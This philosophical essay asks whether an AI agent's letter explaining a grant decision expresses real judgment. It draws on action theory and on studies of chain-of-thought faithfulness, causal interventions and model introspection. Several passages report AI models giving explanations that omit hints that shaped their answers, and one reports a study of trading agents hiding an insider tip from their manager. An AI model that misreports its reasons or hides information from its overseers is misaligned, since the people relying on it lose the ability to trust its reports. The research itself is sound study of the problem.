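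The desire to play the chat game is rather like the desire for a saucer of mud in Anscombe's example. Frankish has no account of what the model wants to play for, and does not claim that it finds anything good in playing. Someone who accepts Anscombe's demand for such an account could conclude that this is not a want in her sense, only a pattern in what the model produces. Frankish could probably accept that conclusion, because he deliberately chose an undemanding theory of desire.

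The argument for attributing only one desire to an AI system is weaker for agents than for chatbots. Frankish attributes more desires to people because their talk is connected to a wide range of other behaviour, and an agent that moves money also does more than talk. Frankish also points out that models have no needs, but a chess computer has none either, and Frankish still attributes to it a desire to play chess. The case for also attributing a desire to relieve suffering to an agent therefore depends on whether that desire would predict anything about the agent that a desire to do its assigned job would not.

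Goldstein and Levinstein examine both the behaviour and the internal activity of language models, and find the internal evidence much stronger. One of their main examples is a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or describing the board. The researchers then trained a *probe*, a separate program that reads a network's internal activity, to work out whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The network also played successfully from an opening that the researchers had left out of its training, so it had not just memorised games. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from this and other experiments that language models have inner states that carry information about the world, affect what the models write and mirror the structure of what they represent.

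Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Some evidence suggests that they do. In a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously been the responder. Coding agents break a goal into parts, test their work and try something else when a plan fails. But an agent's goals usually come from the user's instructions, and a slight change of wording can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

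They suggest that the instability might be only apparent. A model might always have the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things because it doesn't believe everything it says. The model would then have real beliefs and desires, but this would not help the trustees, because the model's letter would not express those beliefs.

Making a value judgment also takes more than representing a board. To predict human writing, a model has to keep track of what writers and their characters consider good. If a probe found a state that was active whenever the text described something as good, we still wouldn't know whether the model considered the thing good or only registered that people do. An anthropologist can likewise know which dishes a village considers delicacies without wanting to eat them.

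Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue for starting instead with what anyone can observe, that ChatGPT understands questions, answers them, makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes. They then reason that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a subject knows something about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. They also hold that answering is an action, that actions have intentions behind them, and that intentions bring goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with human beings. To the objection that it is "just" autocomplete, they reply that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player.

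The argument needs one more connection to reach an evaluative judgment, from recommending something to believing there is some good in it. Cappelen and Dever treat their connections as reasonable but open to being blocked by strong contrary evidence, and this one seems reasonable in the same way. When a user has asked the model to argue for one side, its readiness to argue for either is contrary evidence, just as we don't infer a barrister's opinion from a speech for the defence. The connection is more plausible when the user has only asked for advice.

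A sceptic will deny that we observe a model recommending anything, since we also say that a guidebook recommends a hotel and don't conclude that the book has goals. Cappelen and Dever can answer that a guidebook doesn't take follow-up questions or change its recommendation when a reader objects. This difference is important, but it is better evidence that ChatGPT understands the request than that it values what it recommends.

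### Recognising reasons as reasons

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether language models recognise reasons as reasons, a question closer to Raz's concerns. Keshet denies that they do, even when they write out long passages of reasoning first. A model may produce several explanations and settle on the most frequent or the most consistent, but on Keshet's view it does not understand them as competing reasons or endorse one as its own conclusion. It might write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as authoritative.

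*Against Coercion* uses cases where models' instructions conflict to argue that current models are responsive to reasons in a weak sense. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a model can't follow a fixed rule to combine these aims when a user asks what it thinks of a friend's mediocre novel. It has to work out what the user wants and find a compromise. The paper asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons could not respond to its own.

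The example of the anthropologist provides one answer, since someone can know what counts as a reason for other people without treating it as a reason. But the example of the novel is better than the question that follows it, because the model has to decide how frank to be in its own reply. We can check whether it becomes franker if the novelist is about to spend all their savings on printing the book. If it does, and still tries to be kind, its behaviour begins to resemble the weighing that Raz describes in the cases of Ben's jump.

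Keshet's example of the promises shows less than it seems to. People also argue for both sides when asked to, and we learn what they think from what they do when nobody has asked. If a model really can't reconcile its two answers, we could find out by showing it both. But Keshet would probably not accept a successful reconciliation as evidence of judgment, because on this view a simulation of reasoning does not commit the system to anything. Keshet similarly replies to interpretationists that treating a system as if it had beliefs helps us predict it but does not make the beliefs meaningful to the system.

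At that point the argument stops relying on how models behave and relies instead on the premise that a genuine agent's states must have meaning for the agent, and that the agent must own its actions as commitments. Keshet needs conditions this strong because the paper is about moral responsibility. Raz instead requires that the agent can tell what counts in favour of an action, and can tell one such consideration from another. A system might conceivably do that without being a fit subject for blame, as young children perhaps do. So one can reject Keshet's conclusion about reasons and still agree that language models are not morally responsible.

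### Whose judgment it would be

If the letter expresses a judgment, the judgment might belong to the network, to the Assistant character that training brings out, or to a role that the charity's instructions set.

The evaluations in a language model's output probably don't belong to the network itself. The network can write as a miser as easily as a philanthropist, and the two disagree about what is worth paying for. Factual beliefs are different, because both characters can draw on the same information about where Balzac married. Unless some preference persists across the characters the network produces, it is hard to see which evaluations could be its own.

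The Assistant is more consistent than the model's other characters because developers train the model to produce it in particular. It can also act outside a story, for example by paying a real clinic, which Hamlet can't do. This doesn't prove that the Assistant makes judgments, but it weakens the objection that, like Hamlet, it judges things only within a story.

The charity might also have told the model that it was a grants officer devoted to public health. Researchers who want to detect deception often get examples of it by putting a model in a fictional scenario that encourages it to deceive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say it is unclear whether such a model intends to deceive anyone or is only playing a deceiver, as instructed. They also found that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a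 statement that looks like a lie may be honest. Similarly, the charity's model might only be playing a devoted grants officer, or the prompt might have led it to believe in the charity's mission.

*Against Coercion* follows the philosophers Beckmann and Butlin in suggesting that the subject is something smaller, a single conversation, in which a model carries information and intentions forward from one token to the next. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the same idea as a way to deal with instability. If a model plays chess in one session and writes poetry in another, there may be two agents, only one of which wants to win at chess. On this view, an agent that intended to send the trustees a report next month would depend on a later agent, working from its notes, to send it.

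What counts as inconsistency depends on whether we attribute judgments to the Assistant across sessions or to a separate agent in each session. If the system funds the clinic in one session and would have funded the library in another, then on the first view the Assistant has no settled view, while on the second two agents may disagree. We could excuse any inconsistency this way by defining the agent narrowly enough. But then a judgment made in one session is little evidence of what the system will judge in the next, and the trustees presumably want to know how it will treat next year's proposals.

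### Speaking and acting

We can often find out what people think by watching what they do when they are not talking, but a chatbot in a conversation does nothing except talk. Smith and colleagues therefore think it is especially hard to attribute beliefs and intentions to a model in simple conversations. They want to distinguish deception that depends on what the deceiver thinks others believe from deception that is only a conditioned response. A dog, for example, may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then play in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. A chatbot's praise of the clinic might likewise be a learned response to a question about charities, and we can compare it only with other things the chatbot writes.

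Anscombe's contrast between the shopping list and the detective's record is also hard to apply to a language model. If a model writes "fund the clinic", the words might be a decision, a prediction of what a sensible adviser would say, or a line in a story. An AI agent's network produces a payment command in the same way as it produces the letter explaining the payment, and only the surrounding program treats the two differently.

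Goldstein and Levinstein reply that writing can be acting. A person who could only send messages could still have beliefs and desires, and people now do a lot through text. This is true, but such a person would send messages to get something done, and would try a different message if the first one failed. A model could do the same, and this is easier to see in an agent with tools, because the payment can go wrong in ways not mentioned in the letter.

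Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models can't even make assertions. Someone who asserts something in a cooperative conversation respects the other person's aims and tries to get things right for them, and we owe respect in return to anyone who respects us in this way. Almotahari holds that we owe language models no such respect, and concludes that they do not respect us in this way. The argument will not persuade anyone who is unsure what we owe to language models. It also leaves open whether they make judgments, since an agent can make a judgment without asserting it. But it does raise the question of what the trustees could learn from the letter if it is not an assertion.

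Defenders of AI assertion, whom Almotahari quotes, compare it to an airport announcement. Passengers learn the same thing whether a person or a computer makes the announcement, because either is reliably connected to the facts about the flight. Similarly, the trustees can learn from the letter that the clinic will relieve more suffering, if the agent is good at assessing proposals. But the letter also states that the agent funded the clinic *because* of this. The trustees can learn that from the letter only if the agent is reliable about what produced its own choice, and skill in assessing proposals doesn't guarantee that.

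### What would count as evidence

The disagreements are partly about which facts matter. For each position, the table gives the evidence it seems to require before we could say that the agent's letter expressed a judgment, and something that would not be enough.

| Position | Evidence that would support a judgment | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | An inner state that represents the relief of suffering and explains why the agent wrote those words | Fluent text that readers can interpret |
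| Lederman and Mahowald on models as libraries | Behaviour that borrowed meaning cannot explain | New sentences made from familiar words |
| Frankish | Behaviour that a desire to relieve suffering predicts and a desire to play the chat game does not | Replies that suit the conversation |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Inner representations that guide choices in a stable way when the wording changes | Representations with no stable effect on choices |
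| Cappelen and Dever | The plain observation that the agent recommends the clinic, without strong evidence to the contrary | A list of the agent's mistakes, as evidence against |
| Keshet | States that have meaning for the system itself, and ownership of its choices as commitments | Moral argument of any quality |
| *Against Coercion* | A mechanism that recognises a sufficient reason to choose otherwise and acts on it | Analysis that never affects what the system does |

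An experiment would bear on most of these positions if it altered what the agent represented about suffering and then checked whether both the payment and the letter changed. It would not bear on Keshet's position, because Keshet's conditions concern what the states mean to the system. It would bear on Raz's thesis only if the altered representation were of suffering as a reason to help, because an agent that only tracked what the trustees cared about might change its payment and letter in the same way.

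## Whether the reasons a model writes down produce its choices

An AI agent might really judge the clinic to be the better cause and still pay it for some other reason, such as its place at the top of the file. In a paper first published in 1963 and included in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Donald Davidson (2001) points out that people can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. He argues that theories of action must account for this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda and believes he can get both at Gus the barber's. Larry goes there for the haircut, though his desire for the soda would also make sense of the visit.

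Davidson's explanation is that Larry's wanting a haircut and believing Gus would provide one caused the visit. He calls such a pair a *primary reason*, which is a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. A primary reason shows that the action had something in its favour from the agent's point of view. Larry's desire for cream soda shows this too, so only causation distinguishes it from his desire for a haircut.

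Davidson was answering philosophers who thought that we explain an action by fitting it into a wider pattern. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver near a turning raises his arm, knowing that he ought to signal and how to do it. Davidson agreed that the pattern makes sense of the movement, but the driver might know all this and raise his arm to wave to a friend. The pattern includes a reason to signal but doesn't show that he acted for that reason. Likewise, the agent's letter to the trustees gives a sensible reason for the payment but doesn't show that this reason led to it.

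### Anscombe's alternative and deviant causes

Anscombe thinks that reasons are interpretations of actions, not causes of them. When people say that love of truth caused a man to speak, she takes them to mean that he spoke *in that* he loved the truth. Singh explains that, for Anscombe, a reason is part of an action's structure. Someone who waves to get a friend's attention understands the waving as a way of getting it, and this understanding makes it the action it is. No separate mental state has to occur first and cause the arm to move.

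Anscombe's best argument against Davidson uses his own example. A climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand slips. His want and his belief have caused the movement they would have justified, but he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Davidson can reply that a reason has to cause the action in the right way. Anscombe answers that no causal connection we could identify would be the right one, since we could still ask whether the man let go to get rid of the weight. According to Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Davidson himself thought it hopeless to specify the right kind of causal history.

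Other causal theorists require the reason to keep guiding the movement. If the rope had been sticky, a man letting go on purpose would have pulled his fingers free, whereas the climber's slipping fingers would not have moved differently. This handles the climber's case well and resembles Raz's requirement that corrections serve the reason.

Philosophers who side with Anscombe also need to answer the question about Larry. Some philosophers who reject causal theories appeal to what a person would have done if circumstances had been different. If Mary would have eaten her asparagus even if it had not been delicious, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. They hold that such facts depend on the purpose of the action, not on a causal relation between a mental state and a movement. So they can accept much of the evidence Davidson would want, but they interpret it differently.

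Suppose researchers removed whatever in the AI agent represents the relief of suffering, and the agent then funded the library instead of the clinic. On Davidson's view, removing a real reason must normally change the choice in this way, but so can removing a cause that led to the choice through a deviant chain and was not the agent's reason. If the agent still funded the clinic, the relief of suffering was probably not its reason, unless a second cause was also sufficient and produced the choice instead. Anscombe would deny that either result could establish what the payment was for. But she checked what the man at the pump said about his aims against what he did, and she could use the experiment for the same kind of check.

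The larger difficulty for her view is how much authority it gives to an agent's own understanding. As Singh reads her, she has to deny that a person could sincerely cite one reason after acting on a different, unconscious one. Many philosophers find that hard to believe even of people. To apply her view to the AI agent, we would first have to know that the letter expresses an understanding of the payment, which is the point in doubt. Causal tests at least let us make some progress without assuming that it does.

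### Reasoning before a choice and explanation after it

The agent wrote to the trustees after it had paid the clinic, so the letter cannot have caused the payment and can at most report what did. Reasoning text that the agent wrote before the payment could have contributed to it, because the model computed the payment command partly from that text.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows how easily a model's later report can seem to describe an earlier choice. Shkolnikov gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, and so was the model's state, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread over all ten. When the text had given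 the model a secret choice at the start, the model named that choice with about 99.9 per cent probability.

Explanations followed the same pattern. When the program picked an option at random and added it to the text, the model explained whichever option had been added. But when the text had included a choice and a reason for it from the beginning, the model gave that reason when asked. So an explanation given after a choice can be accurate if the reason is already in the text. The AI agent's letter might likewise repeat what its reasoning text had said about suffering, in which case the letter would be only as reliable as that text.

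Models also write some of their reasoning after they have settled on a choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes how researchers interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points as it reasoned about which way to move on a grid, and made it choose immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text explicitly announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens.

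### Hints the model does not mention

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what actually produced its output. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set several conditions for it. The stated steps must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must not come from a hidden motive instead, and the text must include every critical cause. They also require sound reasoning, but less strictly, since a faithful account of a model that reasons badly would contain bad reasoning.

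The simplest way to test whether a model's explanation leaves something out is to introduce a known influence on its answer and see if the model mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. On later questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models defended these answers in detail but never mentioned the position. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that models could reach correct answers from reasoning that contained errors, which suggests that the answers did not depend entirely on the written steps.

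Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models that write long reasoning before they answer, and included an answer in the question as a hint. The models usually gave the hinted answer, and would often have given a different one without the hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Other summaries of the same work put the rate below 20 per cent.

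Lindsey and colleagues traced a model's internal computation in a case where its written reasoning was misleading. The model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote what looked like a calculation, but it had worked backwards from the hinted answer, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

Suppose the charity's file contained a note that the chair of the trustees preferred the clinic, and that the agent would have funded the library without the note. The agent's letter omits the note's influence, which the trustees would want to know about. But suffering may still have played a part in the choice. The note might have decided the matter alone, or it might have led the agent to read the clinic's proposal more closely and find more merit in it. Zaman and Srivastava, whom Barez and colleagues cite, warn that measuring unfaithfulness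 by counting unmentioned hints can exaggerate it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured whether a model's reasoning still made a difference to its answer when the question included a hint. They had the model continue many times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same answer. They call a step *consequential* if it changes the probability of that answer by more than 0.1. They gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 descriptions of everyday conflicts in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, the model sided with the writer 37 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of its responses contained a consequential step. With a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, it sided with the writer 95 per cent of the time, and only 15 per cent of its responses contained a consequential step, so in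 most hinted cases no step in the reasoning made much difference to the verdict. These were moral verdicts with reasons attached, so they are closer to the agent's letter than sums are.

Consequential steps are also hard to recognise. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The probability of its final answer did not change the first time, but rose from about 52 to 94 per cent the second time, when the model suspected the coordinates of a particular point. Only 1.8 per cent of steps in the small model's solutions to mathematics problems were consequential. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify these steps from the text, and even the best untrained judge achieved only a ninth of the highest score that the noise in the measurements allowed. Judges trained for the task did much better on wrong solutions but remained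 poor on correct ones.

A step that isn't consequential in this sense may still be necessary. Du and colleagues mention a logic problem that a strong model solves from any starting point. Working out one part of the expression doesn't raise the probability of success, because the model would have worked it out anyway. If the AI agent always notices that the clinic will relieve more suffering, the sentence where it notices this will also score zero, even though the agent's choice may depend entirely on that point.

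### Altered and transplanted reasoning

A more direct way to test whether reasoning text has an effect is to change it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, introduced an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the model carried the error through to a wrong answer, the written step had influenced the outcome. The table gives the percentage of continuations in which this happened.

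| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma had originally answered 86.5 per cent of the mathematics questions correctly, but only 57.9 per cent of the hard reasoning questions. Jia and Mu conclude that a model depends more on its written reasoning the harder it finds the task. The type of alteration might also have explained the difference, because they had altered numbers in the mathematics problems and claims in the others, so they tried swapping the two. False claims still misled Gemma in only 6.5 per cent of the school mathematics cases, while altered numbers misled it in 64.5 per cent of cases on harder arithmetic. People who checked a random sample of the results found that the error had really carried over in 24 per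 cent of cases on the hard reasoning tasks, which was lower than the original figure but still higher than on the easier tasks.

Jia and Mu treat DeepSeek, which had extra training in reasoning, as an exception. It followed few errors, which suggests that such training makes a model better at resisting them. But its results across question types fit their conclusion better than they allow, because it followed the fewest errors on the general knowledge questions, where it also did best. All three models are small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

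Jia and Mu sometimes call reasoning on easy tasks "decorative", but their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. It measures whether a model will follow a false step, and a model that uses its written reasoning carefully should often reject one. Similarly, if someone changes a figure in an accountant's notes and the accountant still arrives at the right total, we can't conclude that the original figure was unused, because the accountant may have noticed the change.

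In the experiments with gpt-oss-20b in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the researchers combined the description of one position on the grid with the beginning of the model's reasoning from another position, where it had made a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the move it had made in the position the reasoning came from, depending on how much of that reasoning the researchers included. It gave 13 to 17 per cent to the move it had originally made in the position described.

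Adding a single sentence to the model's reasoning could change its move. The researchers interrupted the reasoning and inserted a statement that the model's second choice was the correct move. If the model had given less than 70 per cent probability to the move it would otherwise have made, it switched every time. Even when that probability was above 95 per cent, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases, so interruption by itself had little effect. These results also qualify the finding that the model's preference settles halfway through. A contrary sentence could usually still change a settled preference, but the model seldom wrote one itself.

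### Changes inside the model

Editing a model's written reasoning tests the effect of the text, but a reason might affect the choice without being written down. Researchers can also change a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In the grid world, they could predict from the activations how decided the model was, but they could hardly control its choice. When they added a pattern associated with a certain move, the model made that move 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than with a random pattern of the same size. Replacing all the activations for the last dozen reasoning tokens with those from another decision worked in at most 20.8 per cent of cases. The researchers do not conclude that the model made no use of this information, since other interventions might have worked. Likewise, if editing the AI agent's representation of suffering failed to change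 its payment, that would not show that suffering was irrelevant.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had more success with a different method. They used a second network to separate a model's activations into many features and treated each feature as a concept. They identified the concepts that were active both when the model answered a question immediately and when it answered after reasoning, then removed these shared concepts. Across five models and four sets of questions, this generally lowered the probability of the answer much more than removing the same number of other concepts.

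However, the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. When the overlap was above the median, the effect was above its own median 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Wang and colleagues also found that concepts with a large effect did not always appear in the written reasoning. So even if the concept of suffering were active in both the agent's reasoning and its choice, we could not infer from this how much it contributed.

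### What a causal test could show about the clinic

Researchers could run similar tests on the agent that chose between the clinic and the library. They could add the note about the chair's preference, reverse the sentence in the agent's reasoning about which project will relieve more suffering, or attach reasoning from a case in which the agent funded a library. The results are hard to predict from experiments with mathematics and grids, because neither project is correct in the way that a numerical answer is. But if the clinic is far better, the agent may well choose it whatever reasoning it is given, while in a close case one sentence might determine its choice.

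Suppose the reversed sentence makes the agent fund the library. The written reason can then cause the choice, as Davidson requires, but it may do so in the wrong way. "Suffering" and "clinic" occur together so often in human writing that the word "suffering" alone might make a payment to the clinic more likely, much as the climber's thought loosened his grip. Researchers could check for this by writing that the clinic will *increase* suffering. An agent that still paid the clinic would be responding to the word rather than the consideration.

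An agent that passed this check might do whatever its reasoning text recommends. Reasoning text that governs a payment works like the shopping list in Anscombe's example, whereas a letter written afterwards is more like the detective's record. But suppose a stranger swaps the list in the man's pocket for another one, and he buys cat food although he has no cat. The list caused his purchases, but we would say that he had stopped thinking about what he needed. If transplanted reasoning can make the agent fund a library that its own file shows to be nearly worthless, then the text causes the agent's choice in the same way. People also reasonably trust their own notes, but an agent that had judged the two projects would have some ability to notice when the notes conflict with the proposals.

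### Goals that come from the prompt

The charity may have told the agent to relieve as much suffering as it could. That instruction might both cause the payment and make sense of it. Shkolnikov compares a model in this position to a person reading out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the deception comes from the script, not the reader. On this view, a goal that the prompt assigns to a character does not thereby become the model's goal. Shkolnikov reserves the word "agency" for behaviour driven by an objective of the system's own.

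This differs from Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for it, though Shkolnikov presents the two as parallel. Davidson asks whether a reason caused an action, not where the reason came from. Larry may want a haircut only because his mother told him he needed one. A human grants officer also gets aims from the charity and can still come to care about them. People would have very few goals of their own if goals that came from outside didn't count.

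The more important question is whether a supplied goal guides the agent. Shkolnikov tested this with a fictional trading system that had used an insider tip and then had to report to its manager. Telling Gemma 4 that its objective was to maximise returns made it 12 percentage points more inclined to hide the tip when hiding it would protect the profits, but also 3 points more inclined to hide it when doing so would lose them. Qwen 3.6 showed the same pattern. A trader who cared about returns would have become more willing to confess in the second case. The result is only suggestive, because the models did not reliably register which outcome would be more profitable, but it shows how a supplied goal might affect behaviour without guiding it. For example, an agent told to relieve suffering might come to favour clinics in general, including clinics that relieve less suffering than the library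 would.

An agent might follow the instruction intelligently without judging the relief of suffering to be good. If the charity changed the instruction to promoting literacy, the agent might fund the library just as competently and write an equally convincing letter. A barrister can similarly switch sides and still see some good in doing the job well. Such an agent's judgment, if it made one, would be that the assignment was worth carrying out. The relief of suffering would explain why the clinic fitted the assignment, and the letter would mislead the trustees if they took it to express the agent's own view of what matters.

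### What one unfaithful explanation leaves open

Suppose the tests show that the letter was wrong and that the chair's preference decided the payment. The agent may still have made a judgment, because Davidson's gap also allows for an agent that has a reason and does not act for it. The agent may have judged that the clinic would do more good, but the note may have determined the payment before that judgment could. Davidson also holds that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent thinks best. Alternatively, the agent may have acted on a different judgment, for instance that it is good to do what the chair wants, and not disclosed it.

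People give inaccurate explanations too. Raz's vengeful man does so sincerely, and we do not conclude that he cannot evaluate anything. If an agent's explanations were wrong in most of the cases researchers checked, the trustees would have good reason to ignore its letters, but they would still need other evidence to decide whether it made judgments.

A faithful explanation could also fail to express a judgment. Suppose the agent wrote that it had paid the clinic because that proposal came first in the file, and the tests confirmed this. Its letter would be accurate, but it would give the trustees no reason to think the agent had seen anything good in the clinic.

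## Whether a model can report what it weighed

The agent may have weighed more than one consideration when it funded the clinic. Suppose it writes to the trustees again to say that it gave relieving suffering a weight of 0.7 and saving money a weight of 0.3. The trustees can't check these weights against the payment alone, even though they are more precise than the earlier reason, "because it will relieve more suffering".

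The clinic might score 8 for suffering relieved and 3 for money saved, and the library 4 and 9. If suffering has weight *w* and money has weight 1 − *w*, the clinic's total is 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 5*w*, and the library's is 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 5*w*. The clinic's total is higher whenever *w* is above 0.6. So an agent that reports a weight of 0.7 funds the clinic whether its true weight is 0.7 or 0.95.

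A different choice would separate them. Suppose a vaccination programme scores one point more than a playground on suffering and four points less on money. The programme wins only if *w* is above 0.8, so the agent at 0.95 funds the vaccinations and the agent at 0.7 funds the playground. In general, a project that is *a* points better on suffering and *b* points worse on money wins when *w* is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). Each choice shows only whether *w* is above or below that threshold, so finding the weight takes many choices with different thresholds. Real options also have more than two features, and agents do not always choose consistently. Researchers therefore often use logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. They can then compare these weights with the ones the agent reports.

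### Reports of random preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They made up 100 customers, each of whom chose between two things of one kind. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each customer's options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. For each customer, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. They trained the models on 5,000 choices that followed from these weights, but never showed them the weights.

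Each model then made 50 new choices for every customer, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the model's weights. The estimates correlated closely with the intended weights, so the models had learned most of the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to state only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. These reports correlated with the weights estimated from the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights. This is far better than chance, but a report of any single weight could still be badly wrong.

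The models could not have worked out the weights from common sense, because the weights were random. As a check, the researchers asked the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the same questions. Their answers had almost no correlation with the trained models' weights. The trained models also could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they never chose and reported in the same conversation.

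Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the customers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They also tested the models on 100 new customers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had learned no special preferences for these customers, so they had to rely on the weights they already had.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
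|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights behind the choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original model's reports and trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports and learned weights, before training in self-report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports and learned weights, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports and existing weights, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reports and existing weights, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

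The results for existing weights are closest to the case of the grant-making agent, whose priorities nobody drew at random, but they are also the hardest to interpret. A model could use common sense about cereal both to choose for Jean Valjean and to report its weights, and the training in self-report may only have taught it to express that common sense in suitable numbers. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that most of the models they tested gave better reports than chance before learning any special preferences, and suggest the same explanation.

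### A stored fact or the decision itself

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) consider the experiment with random weights the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they deny that it shows a model monitoring its decisions. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have stored the fact that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and the model may retrieve this fact when asked. Similarly, a man may know he is impatient because his family has told him so, and report it accurately without noticing any impatience. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and take no position on whether their models introspect.

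Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in the strong sense. The model's report must depend on something inside the model that nobody could recover from its input alone, and the model must represent its own states *as* its own states. An accurate report doesn't establish that the second condition is met. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too high, and it would often be right without representing anything about itself.

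In an experiment of Jack Lindsey's, researchers add a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Singh and colleagues repeated this with several open models and added trials in which they changed only the prompt, for instance by telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they failed to distinguish changes to the prompt from changes to their activations. They may have detected only that something was odd.

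Lindsey takes a more favourable view of the research on preferences. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which researchers made a model seek risks just by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. The model still showed awareness of this tendency, and Lindsey concludes that such awareness is at least partly introspective. Using a fixed pattern makes it less likely that the model was reporting a separately stored fact. But the same pattern might make the model more likely both to take risks and to use the word "risk", without one causing the other.

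Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, who worked on the experiment with random weights, call this problem *causal bypassing*. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, they point out that a model with a stored belief that it is risk-seeking would keep reporting this even if it somehow stopped seeking risks.

Their example suggests a way to separate the two explanations. Suppose an agent's choices fit a weight of 0.9 on suffering, and it reports 0.9. Without training it further, researchers could alter whatever carries that weight inside the model until its choices fit 0.3, then ask for the weight again in a new conversation. If the agent still reports 0.9, it is retrieving a stored fact. If it reports 0.3, its report depends on what drives its choices, provided that the alteration did not also change the report directly. This condition is hard to meet, because researchers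 can seldom be sure that they have changed only one thing in a network.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models' reports about single neurons, which are easier to isolate than preferences. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, they trained small models to report how active one of their own neurons was at a given word. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's activity with a different value, the reports often didn't change to match, and for neurons in the later layers they were usually no better than chance. The models had apparently learned to predict the activity from other signals that normally accompany it. Including replaced values in the training largely fixed this. So a model's reports can be accurate in every ordinary case without depending on what they describe.

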